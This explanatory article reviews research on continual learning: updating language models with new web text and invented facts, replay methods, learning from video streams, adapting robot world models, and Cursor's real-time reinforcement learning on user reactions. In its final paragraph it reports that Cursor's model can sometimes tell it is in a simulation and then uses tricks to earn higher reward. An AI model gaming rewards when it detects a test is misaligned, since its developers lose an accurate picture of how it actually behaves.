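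The developer can train all the weights or only an adapter. In a test on the 3-billion-weight Llama, an adapter of width 256 scored 0.534 on questions about events after the cutoff, compared with 0.540 for full training and 0.484 for the original model. The adapter saved memory but no time, because every example still passes through the whole frozen network.

The update changes a base model, which only continues text, so the developer has to repeat the post-training to turn it into an assistant. Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and often direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. After supervised fine-tuning, the updated 7-billion-weight OLMo2 answered 53 per cent of all the news questions correctly, against 48 per cent for a version that had skipped the update.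 DPO widened the lead by one percentage point. The 8-billion-weight Llama, updated at the same low learning rate, led the version without the update by one point after supervised fine-tuning and trailed it by two after DPO. A Llama updated at ten times that rate kept a small lead at both stages. With only two base models, it is unclear whether the difference comes from the model family or from something else in the recipe.

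### What the six models gained

The last step is to test the model on questions from before and after its cutoff. Öncel and colleagues used Daily Oracle, a benchmark that automatically turns each day's news into true/false and four-option questions. For the models with the December 2023 cutoff, there were about 25,000 questions from before the cutoff and 9,700 from after it.

Their main measure is Macro-F1. For each possible answer, F1 combines precision P (how often the model is right when it gives that answer) and recall R (how many of the questions with that answer it gets):

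F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, so a model that favours one answer scores lower. On a balanced true/false set, a model that always says "true" gets half the questions right but has a Macro-F1 of 0.33.

| Model | Original training tokens per weight | Change after cutoff | Change before cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
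| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo2-1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The mean gain was 0.043 on after-cutoff questions and 0.027 on earlier ones. Models originally trained on less text per weight tended to gain more, but Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit the pattern, and with six models the correlation could easily be due to chance. Retraining two of the models moved their scores by up to 0.015, so the changes in the smallest Llama are too small to mean much. Part of the gain also came from more balanced answering. On after-cutoff true/false questions, Gemma's Macro-F1 rose by 0.11 but its accuracy rose by only 0.04.

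Every updated model's average score on thirteen standard tests of general ability stayed within 0.01 of its original's. Some larger changes on individual tests cancelled out in the average. OLMo2-7B fell from 0.64 to 0.58 on a test of common sense and from 0.92 to 0.88 on arithmetic, but rose from 0.79 to 0.84 on yes/no reading questions.

Only about 1 per cent of the Daily Oracle questions came from articles in the high-quality training slice, and the models improved about as much on a separate set of questions written from articles they had been trained on. Öncel and colleagues take this as evidence that the gain does not come from memorised pages. They also wrote questions from pages published after the last training crawl. Five of the six models improved on these too, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. They attribute this gain to knowledge and reasoning that are better aligned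 with the period.

The models also improved on questions about events that took place after their training text ended, and this gain was about two-thirds as large as the main one. They can't have learned those outcomes from the text, but they may have picked up useful background or become better at this kind of question. An experiment with repeated updates found a similar pattern. Öncel and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on three consecutive half-years of text and tested it after each. Its score on questions about the first half of 2025 rose from 0.507 to 0.566 after training on only the text from early 2024. It then rose to 0.576 with the text from late 2024 and to 0.589 with the text from 2025 itself. Only the 2025 text could have taught the model the answers, and the gain from that text is within the variation between repeated runs.

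The same experiment gave more encouraging results on forgetting. After three rounds, the model scored 0.535 on questions from 2020 to 2023, compared with 0.536 at the start. Its results for recent periods almost matched those from training on all the text at once.

### Counting the answers that changed

A steady average can conceal a lot of turnover. Öncel and colleagues therefore count acquisition, the share of questions that go from wrong to right, and forgetting, the share that go from right to wrong:

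net change = acquisition − forgetting

For OLMo2-7B on after-cutoff true/false questions, acquisition was 25.3 per cent and forgetting 13.1 per cent. The original model got about 54 per cent right, so for 1,000 questions the accounts look roughly like this:

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 409 | 131 | 540 |
| Wrong before | 253 | 207 | 460 |
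| Total | 662 | 338 | 1,000 |

The update corrected 253 wrong answers and made 131 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 122. Those 131 were nearly a quarter of the answers the model had right before the update. The counts are approximate, because the paper's separate list of accuracies gives the updated model 63 per cent instead of 66.

Some of this turnover is probably guesswork. Per 1,000 two-option questions, a model that guessed at random both times would change about 250 answers from wrong to right and another 250 from right to wrong, without learning or forgetting anything. With four options, where lucky guesses are rarer, the tested model gained 118 correct answers per 1,000 and lost 60. The net change is more reliable than the gains or losses alone, although the individual errors still matter to people who ask those questions.

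No setting that Öncel and colleagues tried produced large gains with almost no losses. Across 191 measurements, with different models, learning rates and data, the best-fitting line was

forgetting = 0.60 × acquisition + 0.025

On this line, for every ten additional answers an update corrects, the model loses six that it previously got right. An update has to correct about 6 per cent of answers before it corrects more than it loses, and updates did so in 82 per cent of the settings.

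### Twenty facts, one at a time

Much smaller updates can do much more damage. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

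One experiment compared training on the same statement repeated in two formats with training on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. Models trained on the repeated statement could often recite a fact without being able to use it. For example, when asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, such a model might give an answer that correctly stated the rule for when Zorvathine melts but left out that the vessel would melt. Accepting answers that merely stated the fact raised these models' accuracy by 26 to 28 percentage points, compared with only 3 or 4 points for models trained on varied examples.

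The gap was far wider after all twenty updates. The model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen facts when every update had used repeated statements, and 46 per cent when every update had used varied examples. For a second set of facts, the figures were 3 and 37 per cent.

O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact into a model, followed by ten others, and varied the training data for the first fact and the later ones separately. Whether the model retained the first fact depended mainly on how they taught the later ones. It correctly answered 44 to 48 per cent of questions about the first fact when they used varied examples for the later ten, but 8 or 9 per cent when they used repeated statements. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference.

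O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the repeatedly trained model may have lost access to old facts without erasing them, though they did not show that anyone could recover the facts. For facts that the model could no longer use at all, the original sentence kept a median of 69 per cent of the boost in probability it had received when the model learned it. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained something from a fact written later.

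The varied examples did not protect the model's general ability. After twenty updates with them, its average score on a 100-question test of mathematics, general knowledge and format-following fell from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent. Its accuracy in using a new fact that O'Neill and colleagues supplied in its input also fell, from 83.3 to 73.9 per cent. The general test is small, but a drop of almost 19 points, averaged over three runs, is unlikely to be due to chance.

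### Can replay explain the difference?

Training on 480 short examples, 24 for each of twenty facts, hurt performance on a general test more than training on 6 billion tokens of web text did in the other study. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but the results are compatible. Most addresses in the web crawls had appeared in earlier crawls, so the models kept training on familiar material while they learned new material. Öncel and colleagues say this is the main reason scores on old news held up. The other model trained on the invented facts without any old material, and nothing in the training objective penalised it for getting worse at arithmetic.

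Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested how much replay can do on its own. They had a frozen copy of the model generate text, and trained the new model on fresh data while penalising changes in its predictions on that text:

L = L_new + λ · D_KL(p_old ‖ p_new)

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data. D_KL is the KL divergence between the old model's next-word probabilities, p_old, and the new model's, p_new, and λ sets its weight. The original training data isn't needed, because the model supplies a substitute.

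In the simplest test, a tiny model learned four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. Without replay, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. When it also trained on self-generated examples of those tasks, it forgot nothing. In a larger test, a 205-million-parameter model trained on educational web pages and then on mathematics. Replaying self-generated text protected it from forgetting about as well as replaying the original pages. Replay also made training faster by allowing high learning rates, which would otherwise cause more forgetting.

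The method also worked on a finished assistant. Given only a marker for the beginning of a text, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced passages like those in its original training data. With a KL penalty on these passages, the model learned to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while its scores on general tests barely fell. Another developer's training data worked equally well as replay under the same penalty. But when Marek and colleagues used the ordinary next-word loss on that data, the model forgot more than it did with no replay. They suggest that this loss makes the model learn the unfamiliar text, whereas the penalty only keeps its predictions from changing.

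Replay has a limit when a network has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-weight model on 17,000 tokens per weight, mostly English, and then taught it Spanish. It could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model of the same design trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve in Spanish without that loss. This fits the news results, where the model with by far the most training text per weight was the only one that got worse on after-cutoff questions. However, that was only one model, and it got only slightly worse.

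These experiments support the replay explanation because they change only the replay. They do not settle whether it holds for the news, because most of the models had at most 46 million weights and most tests involved a single new task instead of a long series of updates. Variety is another possible explanation. In the twenty-fact study, varied examples that included no old facts still preserved far more earlier facts than repeated statements did. A web crawl is very varied and also full of old material, so the two studies cannot separate these effects. The learning rate is a less likely cause, since Öncel and colleagues trained adapters at similar rates without a comparable decline.

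It would help to repeat the twenty updates with self-generated text mixed in, and to repeat the web update after removing all the revisited pages. The second test looks possible on OLMo2, which Öncel and colleagues chose partly because its training data is open. They say developers rarely publish their training data, so for most models nobody can tell exactly which pages are new.

Replay may also work against an update. If a frozen copy of the model still gives last year's prime minister as the current one, the text it generates will sometimes repeat the error, and a penalty on changed predictions will pull the model back towards the old answer. Marek and colleagues taught their models new skills, such as Spanish and Verilog, where this conflict hardly arises. For news, a developer would probably have to filter outdated claims out of the replay text.

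### Training on news from an invented future

Real news makes a poor long-term test of these methods, because today's events soon enter the training data of newer models. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) used fictitious news articles to address this. Other benchmarks alter a known fact, for instance by moving the United Kingdom to Oceania. But such an edit conflicts with other facts, such as British teams playing in European football, so a failure may reflect the absurdity of the edit. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight Llama on such edits to well-known facts, and it correctly answered only 17.9 per cent of questions about related facts. Most of the twenty invented facts also conflicted with what Qwen3 had learned in training, which may be another reason those updates went so badly.

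Zheng and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Zhejiang University, built ParallelEvents, a benchmark of 41 plausible events set between 2030 and 2035, including a football World Cup in 2034 and a typhoon that hits Japan. The events involve 24,530 people, places and other entities. Language models drafted the events, and people checked them, editing about 35 per cent of the entities. The details have to be consistent. For example, a storm's wind speed has to match its severity, and two disasters cannot strike the same place at the same time. Some questions ask for a single fact, some require a chain of about three facts, and some ask about consequences that are not stated in the benchmark.

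Their training method, Synapse, begins with a larger "teacher" model that turns the facts into news articles of about 1,000 words. The model being updated trains on these with the next-word objective. The teacher then writes questions with a good answer, which includes the reasoning, and a bad one, which may be outdated, invented or a needless refusal. Some questions concern things nobody has told the model, and for these the good answer is to decline. Synapse trains on the pairs with DPO, using the loss

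−log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

π(y₊) and π(y₋) are the probabilities the model gives to the good and bad answers, and π₀ is the model before this stage. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the good answer's probability, relative to π₀, grows faster than the bad answer's. Training on the pairs teaches the model to stop giving the old answer, in addition to the new facts it would learn from articles alone.

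Zheng and colleagues inserted 542 facts into models from three families and report an improvement of 14.23 percentage points over earlier methods. According to Inc. Russia, the updated Llama reached 73.67 per cent against 63.32 for one of the best alternatives, and Gemma reached 79.07 against 53.73. Synapse did best on the harder questions, which require connecting several facts or working out their consequences.

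Existing methods that retrieve facts without changing the weights did badly on Llama, averaging 17.09 per cent. This is limited evidence against retrieval, because the model declined to answer 72.53 per cent of the time, even when the relevant facts were in its input. A model that used its input more readily might do much better. Inc. Russia also reports that retrieval did better on exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed, which the updated models sometimes got wrong. The updated Synapse model had the highest accuracy on every type of question when it was also given ten retrieved facts.

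None of this work involves learning from a live feed yet. Öncel and colleagues trained on pages that crawlers gathered over as much as sixteen months, and even their repeated updates each covered half a year. Synapse starts from a finished list of facts that people have checked for consistency, and Inc. Russia notes that nobody has tested it continuously on real news. A live system would have to build such a list from conflicting reports, some of them false or planted, while the story was still changing.

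Training may not be the slowest part of an update. In the web study, the two models that Öncel and colleagues tracked during training stopped improving after about a third of the run, and every run fitted on one machine with eight graphics processors. But they recommend updating the base model before supervised fine-tuning, so the developer has to repeat the post-training and test the assistant again after each update. A developer could do this every few months, but daily updates would leave little time to examine the results, and the assistant would still need retrieval for events later the same day.

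## Learning from a continuous video stream

A system that learns from a live camera gets frames in the order the camera takes them. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, the system sees each frame only once unless it is stored, and it has to learn as fast as new frames arrive. A developer who updates a language model from the news can instead collect text for months, drop the duplicates and shuffle the rest before training.

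An assistant with frozen weights avoids all this because it takes in the frames only as input. It can still appear to learn. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) changed the physics of a simulated maze so that an agent moved faster or lost speed sooner. A frozen model still reached 76 to 82 per cent of its goals, compared with 83 or 84 per cent under the old physics. The researchers suggest that it inferred the new physics from the last three frames in its input.

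### How little each frame adds

A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much information a correlated stream contains:

N_eff = N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

N is the number of frames and ρ is the correlation between one frame and the next. N_eff is the number of independent frames that would give an equally precise estimate of an average, assuming the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further frame. Ten minutes of video at 30 frames a second is 18,000 frames. If ρ is 0.99, an illustrative value, those frames carry about as much information as 90 independent frames, or one every seven seconds. N_eff depends heavily on ρ, falling to 9 if ρ is 0.999 and rising to almost 950 if ρ is 0.9.

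Shuffling those ten minutes would not add any information, but shuffling a longer recording helps because each batch can then draw on many scenes. A batch of 512 frames picked at random from a day of video might show hundreds of places, while 512 consecutive frames at 15 a second cover 34 seconds of one street. *I Have a Stream* (Martinović, Knobel and Asano, 2026) measured the difference with a pretrained image model that turns each picture into a list of numbers. On a scale where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, frames in the same batch of a London walking tour had an average similarity of 0.665, compared with 0.004 for a shuffled collection of photographs.

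A system that learns from live video must also keep up with the camera. If it updates after every four frames at 25 frames a second, it has 0.16 seconds to make a prediction, measure the error and change its weights. Researchers usually train on recordings, which they can process at any speed, so a good result doesn't show that the same system could keep up with live video.

### A day of video in order

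Much of the recent work starts from *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream*, a 2023 study from Google DeepMind. Carreira, King and colleagues set forgetting aside and asked whether a model could learn from a stream at all. They knew of no public video that ran for many days, so they joined shorter ones into two streams. The first consisted of 21,704 videos from cameras worn on the head or glasses, and the second of 1,199 videos of indoor rooms. The typical video lasted about nine minutes in the first stream and one minute in the second, so the scene changed more often than it would for a camera fixed to a wall. In each experiment, the model trained on 24 hours of video.

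At each step the model received four frames and predicted four later ones, usually 0.16 or 0.64 seconds ahead. For the indoor stream, the target could also be a colour-coded map showing either how far away each pixel was or what kind of object it belonged to. Because every target was an image, Carreira and colleagues could use the same network and loss (the squared difference between pixel values) for every task.

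Each model received two scores. The score on the stream it was learning from measured adaptation to its current surroundings, and the score on three and a half hours of other video, with learning switched off, measured generalization. A model can do well on its own stream without learning anything useful, for example by always predicting black when someone turns off the lights for an hour. One dummy program ignored the input frames and repeated the most common colours from the previous target. On labelling objects 0.16 seconds ahead, it scored 0.547 on the stream, against 0.463 for the best stream-trained model. This score measures how far the predicted and true regions overlap, and 1 is perfect.

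Carreira and colleagues found that momentum made learning worse. Momentum means moving the weights along a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest gradient alone:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

Here g is the new gradient and m is the average. β is often 0.9, so the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. In a stream, all ten may come from the same corner of a room, so their errors do not cancel as they would with shuffled data. Carreira and colleagues suggest that momentum then makes the weights accelerate in the wrong direction. Across eight combinations of task, model and prediction distance, RMSProp without momentum did clearly better than Adam, the usual choice, and Adam's variants.

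This finding may depend on the rest of the set-up. When several of the same researchers repeated the pixel-prediction experiment in 2025, AdamW, a common variant of Adam, did about as well as RMSProp. On new indoor video it did better, with an error of 0.033 against 0.041. The new study lowered the learning rate during training, whereas the original kept it constant, which may partly explain the different result.

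How often the weights were updated also mattered. A model can change its weights at every step, or it can add up the gradients from several steps and then make one change. The table shows results for the larger of the two networks, which had 350 million weights.

| Steps between updates | Object labels, own stream (higher is better) | Object labels, new video (higher is better) | Pixel error, new head-camera video (lower is better) |
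|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.251 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.395 | 0.272 | 0.062 |
| 16 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.046 |
| 64 | 0.232 | 0.274 | 0.044 |

A model that updated at every step adapted best to its own stream but usually did worst on others. It learned to predict the objects in the current room and, when tested on another room, labelled objects that were not there. Updating every sixteen steps, or about every two and a half seconds of video, was a reasonable compromise. In a deployed system, the update frequency affects behavior as well as accuracy, since a home robot that adapts quickly to one kitchen may become less reliable in the next.

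### What "matching" shuffled training means

Carreira and colleagues conclude that their best recipe matches IID learning with a batch size of 1. These are the scores on new video for predictions 0.64 seconds ahead:

| Training | Pixel error, head-camera video (lower is better) | Object labels, indoor video (higher is better) | Depth error, indoor video (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 16 clips at a time | 0.055 | 0.295 | 2.038 |
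| Shuffled, one clip at a time | 0.056 | 0.227 | 2.034 |
| In order, one clip at a time | 0.066 | 0.241 | 2.097 |

The model trained on video in order was slightly better at labelling objects than the one trained on shuffled clips, one at a time, but slightly worse at depth and 18 per cent worse at predicting head-camera video. The results were fairly close overall, but the two models differed in more than the order of their data. The one trained in order used RMSProp, had been pretrained to predict video, and combined gradients from several steps before each update. The other used AdamW, had been pretrained on still images, and updated after every clip. Carreira and colleagues found that the first setup did even better on shuffled data, and that the second did not work at all on the stream.

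Their result shows that a careful recipe can make up for the order of the data, compared with an ordinary recipe on single clips. Few developers would train on single clips, and shuffled batches of 16 gave clearly better object labels. Much of the model's ability also came from pretraining on large shuffled batches. The average error on new head-camera video was 0.105 without any pretraining and 0.043 for a model pretrained on video prediction. The experiment is therefore closer to adapting a capable model than to learning to see from a single stream.

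### Removing what successive gradients share

In the follow-up work, Han, Gokay and colleagues, in *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients*, tried to deal with the correlation directly. If the latest gradient mostly repeats the earlier ones, they remove the repeated part and update the weights with what remains:

u = g − (g·c / c·c) c

The vector c is a running average of past gradients, updated after each step to 0.9c + 0.1g. The fraction measures how much of g lies along c, and subtracting that part leaves a vector u at right angles to c.

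Suppose a model has two weights, one controlling the predicted brightness of a room and the other the predicted position of a hand. The room has been darker than predicted for some time, so c = (2, 0). The next frame gives g = (2, 0.5), because the room is still darker than predicted and the hand has now moved. Both g·c and c·c equal 4, so u = (2, 0.5) − (2, 0) = (0, 0.5). With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent would change the first weight by −0.2 and the second by −0.05. The orthogonal version changes only the second. If the same gradient keeps arriving, c slowly turns towards it, and the correction for the hand fades as well.

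In the example, the method discards the correction to the room's brightness even though the prediction for the room may still be too bright. When successive frames have little in common, g and c are already nearly at right angles, so the method changes almost nothing.

Han and colleagues tested the orthogonal step on three kinds of learning. In the first, they trained an image model on a video of a walk through Venice, lasting 1 hour and 50 minutes, and measured how well it recognised objects in photographs. They used DoRA, a method that learns from a single long video by following objects through it. In the second, they used VideoMAE, which hides most of a clip and trains a network to reconstruct it, on 220,000 short clips of people handling objects. The third was the pixel-prediction task from the earlier study. Each comparison used AdamW with and without the orthogonal step.

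| Test | Shuffled, AdamW | In order, AdamW | In order, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects recognised after the Venice walk, % | – | 1.8 | 51.8 |
| Actions recognised, each batch taking neighbouring clips from the same videos, % | 54.9 | 46.1 | 48.0 |
| Actions recognised, each batch mixing videos but successive batches alike, % | 54.9 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| Pixel error on new head-camera video | – | 0.026 | 0.023 |

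The model recognised 74.4 per cent of objects before it was trained on the Venice video. Training reduced this to 1.8 per cent without the orthogonal step and 51.8 per cent with it, so the step prevented a collapse, but the model still got much worse. When it started from random weights, the model reached only 3.1 per cent. Han and colleagues trained for a single pass through the video, whereas the original DoRA training took more than ten days on 16 graphics processors.

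On action recognition, the orthogonal step recovered about two percentage points of a loss of 9 or 25. On a large collection of internet videos, it improved shuffled training by 2.1 points and ordered training by 1.8. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a generally better optimizer and have little to do with streams. Han and colleagues offer another explanation, that even their shuffled batches were correlated enough for the method to help.

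### Near-duplicates within a batch

Training on a stream involves two kinds of repetition, because each batch resembles the next and the frames within a batch resemble each other. Martinović and colleagues tested the first kind alone by shuffling a large photograph collection once, fixing the order, and moving a window through it eight photographs at a time. Successive batches were then almost the same, with a similarity of 0.989, but the photographs within each batch were as varied as before. A model trained this way later classified 77.4 per cent of photographs correctly, the same as one trained normally. A larger model scored 81.6 per cent when trained this way and 81.5 per cent when trained normally.

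Repeated batches did no harm as long as each batch was varied. This makes sense because the gradient from a varied batch is a good estimate of the gradient over all the data, and following it twice is not a problem. A batch from one street gives a poor estimate however the optimizer treats it. *ADVMEM* (2025), a study of models that adapt to 64-frame clips, also reports better results with larger batches and attributes this to the greater number and variety of examples.

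The experiment used masked autoencoders, which hide parts of an image and learn to fill them in. The gradients from successive batches of a plain video stream were slightly opposed, whereas Han and colleagues had found strong agreement with DoRA. Adding the orthogonal optimizer, which is meant to remove such agreement, produced substantial agreement. The correlation between gradients therefore depends on the training method. Masked autoencoders also worked better on streams than two popular methods that learn by comparing images, probably because they treat each frame by itself. A method that learns by telling the images in a batch apart can't do so if they all show the same shopfront.

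Martinović and colleagues then built StreamMAE, a version for video. It varies the colours of each frame, randomly skips more of the network's layers during training, crops each frame around whatever has moved, and ignores three-quarters of the frames in each batch, which loses little information when most of the data is duplicated. They trained it from random weights on up to 95 hours of walking tours and report that it matches a masked autoencoder trained on the same video in shuffled order. Without the changes, a larger model had been nearly ten points behind on labelling street scenes. StreamMAE still learns from a sliding window of recent frames, which it reuses, rather than from one frame at a time, but it needs no long-term store of video.

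### Storing some of the past

Varied crops and a better optimizer don't bring back a scene that has gone. Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018) had already addressed this problem in *Task-Free Continual Learning*, using a program that learned actors' faces from television episodes. It could infer some labels automatically, since two faces in the same picture must belong to different people. The program kept up to 100 of the examples it found hardest. Whenever its loss levelled off, it estimated which weights mattered most for what it had learned, then penalised changes to them in later training. The researchers also applied the method to a robot learning to avoid collisions, and they report better performance in every test.

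The clearest recent evidence comes from *Lifelong Learning of Video Diffusion Models From a Single Video Stream* (Yoo, He and colleagues, 2024). A video diffusion model learns to turn random noise into plausible frames that continue a given clip. Yoo and colleagues trained such models on five streams of a million frames each. With equal amounts of computing, they compared training on shuffled video, training in order, and training in order with replay from a store of earlier clips. The scores below measure the distance between generated and real video, so lower is better. They are for a U-Net, one of the two network designs tested, on video it had not trained on.

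| Stream | Shuffled | In order, with replay | In order, no replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls, fixed set of colours | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Bouncing balls, colours that drift | 5.9 | 5.7 | 343.6 |
| Walk through simulated mazes | 28.5 | 30.7 | 36.9 |
| 1,675 km drive across China | 17.9 | 21.8 | 183.4 |
| Months of Minecraft play | 119.8 | 130.8 | 270.6 |

The two streams of bouncing balls are a controlled test, because the balls move the same way in both and successive frames are equally alike. Without replay, the model learned when the same colours kept returning but failed when the colours slowly changed, because it forgot the old ones. In this test, forgetting did far more damage than the similarity of neighbouring frames. The orthogonal optimizer did not prevent the forgetting, and without replay it scored 345.4 on the drifting colours and 180.0 on the drive.

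Replay requires storage and computing time. On the drive, the store held 2.8 hours of a 14-hour recording, and six of the eight clips in each batch came from it. A quarter of that storage gave only slightly worse results. Even a smaller store holds recordings that may show people who never agreed to appear in them, and a live system may not have the computing time to replay clips. Carreira and colleagues found replay hardly worthwhile, because a store of 10,000 examples improved their object labels by only 2 per cent and made each step several times slower. But they were testing whether a pretrained model could label new rooms, and did not measure what it remembered of the old ones.

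With replay, the gap between streamed and offline training is fairly small. On the driving video, the distance between generated and real video was 22 per cent greater with streamed than with shuffled training for the U-Net, and 15 per cent greater for the Transformer. On Minecraft, the Transformer did slightly better with the stream. Viewers who compared 76 pairs of clips showed no consistent preference. When Yoo and colleagues trained the Minecraft U-Net on another 22 hours of the stream, it roughly caught up with the one trained offline. Without replay, results range from almost no gap, which StreamMAE reports for general visual features, to a complete failure to reproduce earlier scenes.

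In all of these comparisons, the shuffled model learns from the same hours of video as the model trained on the stream, and the models in Yoo and colleagues' study had at most 300 million weights. Commercial models learn offline from much larger and more varied data, and none of these experiments measures how far a model that learned only from its own camera would lag behind them.

### World models that adapt while they act

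A less ambitious approach is to train a model offline, then use the stream to make small corrections to it. Test-time training on video does this for tasks such as labelling objects. The system hides part of the incoming video, trains itself to fill in the missing part, and then does its main task with the adjusted weights. This training needs no labelled data, but Carreira and colleagues note that earlier tests covered only seconds or a few minutes of video. The adjustment is meant to improve the current answer, and the system may discard it afterwards.

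A robot gets an even better signal from acting, because every movement shows whether it predicted the result correctly. Wang and colleagues at New York University and AMI Labs use this signal in AdaJEPA, a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen after an action. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates the list that will follow a given action. To push a block into place, the system searches for actions whose predicted outcome is close to an image of the goal.

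The system carries out only the first few movements of its plan. It then compares the new image with its prediction, takes one gradient step on its five most recent transitions, and plans again. Only the last layers of the encoder and predictor change, and each attempt at a task starts from the original weights. Planning is a much greater obstacle to real-time use than learning, because a planning step takes between a quarter of a second and nearly ten seconds on a powerful graphics processor, and the update adds only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds.

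In simulation, adaptation nearly doubled the success rate on blocks with unfamiliar shapes. It also made up for scarce training data. A model trained on 1,000 examples of a single shape succeeded in 28.1 per cent of attempts on that shape when frozen and 60.8 per cent when adapting. A frozen model trained on 16 times as many examples reached 43.5 per cent. The gains were modest when the block or its target changed to red, probably because the model used colour to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues say that such light corrections cannot fully supply features missing from the original training.

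Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, investigated what these updates teach the model. They returned a simulator to the same state nine times, tried a different action each time, and split the prediction error into a part common to all nine actions and a part specific to each. The common part might seem harmless, since it doesn't change how the actions compare with one another. But the planner measures the distance to a goal. If z is the true outcome, b the common error and g the goal, then

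‖(z + b) − g‖ = ‖z − (g − b)‖

so the planner in effect aims at g − b. If the model always predicts that the block will end up two centimetres too far to the right, the robot will leave it two centimetres to the left of the target and treat the job as done. Adding only AdaJEPA's correction for this common error to a frozen model recovered 91 per cent of the benefit of adapting. AdaJEPA had mostly learned where its aim was off, and very little about how different pushes move a block.

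This affects whether a system should keep what it learns. Niu and colleagues measured the following success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Familiar shape | Shape missing from the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 48.7 | 24.7 |
| Common correction, fitted during the current attempt | 72.0 | 40.7 |
| Common correction, carried over from the previous attempt | 45.3 | 16.0 |
| AdaJEPA | 78.0 | 52.0 |
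| Fast corrections, plus an adapter trained on 100 earlier attempts | 86.7 | 77.3 |

Carrying over the last attempt's correction was worse than not adapting. The best system used two learners. A fast one corrected the current attempt and then reset, while a slow one, a low-rank adapter, learned from many attempts and kept what it learned. The system's advantage over AdaJEPA comes partly from extra experience, because the adapter had already learned from 100 attempts with the same shape.

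In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) never reset their model, and it kept outperforming the frozen one. In each of eight simulated tests, they changed the physics once, for instance by delaying the response to commands. The predictor then learned over 500 attempts while replaying everything since the change. Its planning score averaged 0.571 over that period, against 0.267 for the frozen model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two studies are compatible, because here the same physical change affected every attempt and the model learned from all of them through replay, whereas the failed correction in the other study came from a single attempt. But the physics changed only once in each test, so the results don't show how the model would perform if the change were reversed.

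Zhang and colleagues also froze the encoder and the part of the model that scores outcomes, so the robot could learn what its actions would do without changing what counted as success. This restriction is useful for safety, although a wrong prediction can still lead to a harmful action. AdaJEPA's reset provides another limit by preventing errors from building up from one task to the next.

In *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026), the company Skylark Labs claims to have robots that store each new skill in a small "capsule" linking what the robot perceives to what it does, while the base model stays frozen. The robot adjusts the stored movement geometrically to fit a new situation. The company reports that cases captured on the robot raised the success rate of actions by 13.9 percentage points. In a simulated series of tasks, learning new skills lowered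 performance on earlier ones by 0.5 points, compared with 11.4 for a low-rank adapter. The company also says that people can inspect the capsules and trace where each came from, which would make a bad lesson easier to find than in ordinary weights. These are the company's own figures, and the main results come from its own dataset. It says that the robots extend their skills only to situations slightly outside their training, and that longer field trials are still to come.

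## Retraining a live product on its users' reactions

Several companies already retrain released models on users' reactions, in some cases within an hour. These reactions include keeping the model's suggestions, deleting them or complaining. They are a different signal from the one a robot can get by comparing its predictions with what its camera shows next.

The most detailed account of retraining a language model this way comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its model Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code on a programmer's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor updates the model's weights from users' interactions with it and releases an improved version as often as every five hours.

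### A new version every five hours

In each cycle, the editor first records how programmers respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions, converts the responses into rewards, and uses reinforcement learning to adjust all the weights. It then runs its test suites on the new version to check for significant regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes five hours, including the tests, which leaves little time to examine any one version.

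Cursor keeps the exact reward secret. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital interview, research lead Federico Cassano says only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output.

Live training is also only the last stage. Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an open model, which Cursor trained further on code and then with reinforcement learning in simulated programming environments. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and comparing the attempts shows which choices helped. With a real user, it gets one attempt per request, so the signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch. Failed attempts in simulation only waste computing time, while failed live attempts reach customers. Cassano adds that the model must be good before live training can start, because people won't give feedback on a model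 they don't use.

Live training involves real users, who are much harder to simulate than their computers. It also removes a gap between training and use. According to Cassano, the model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment and then uses tricks that earn a higher reward there.

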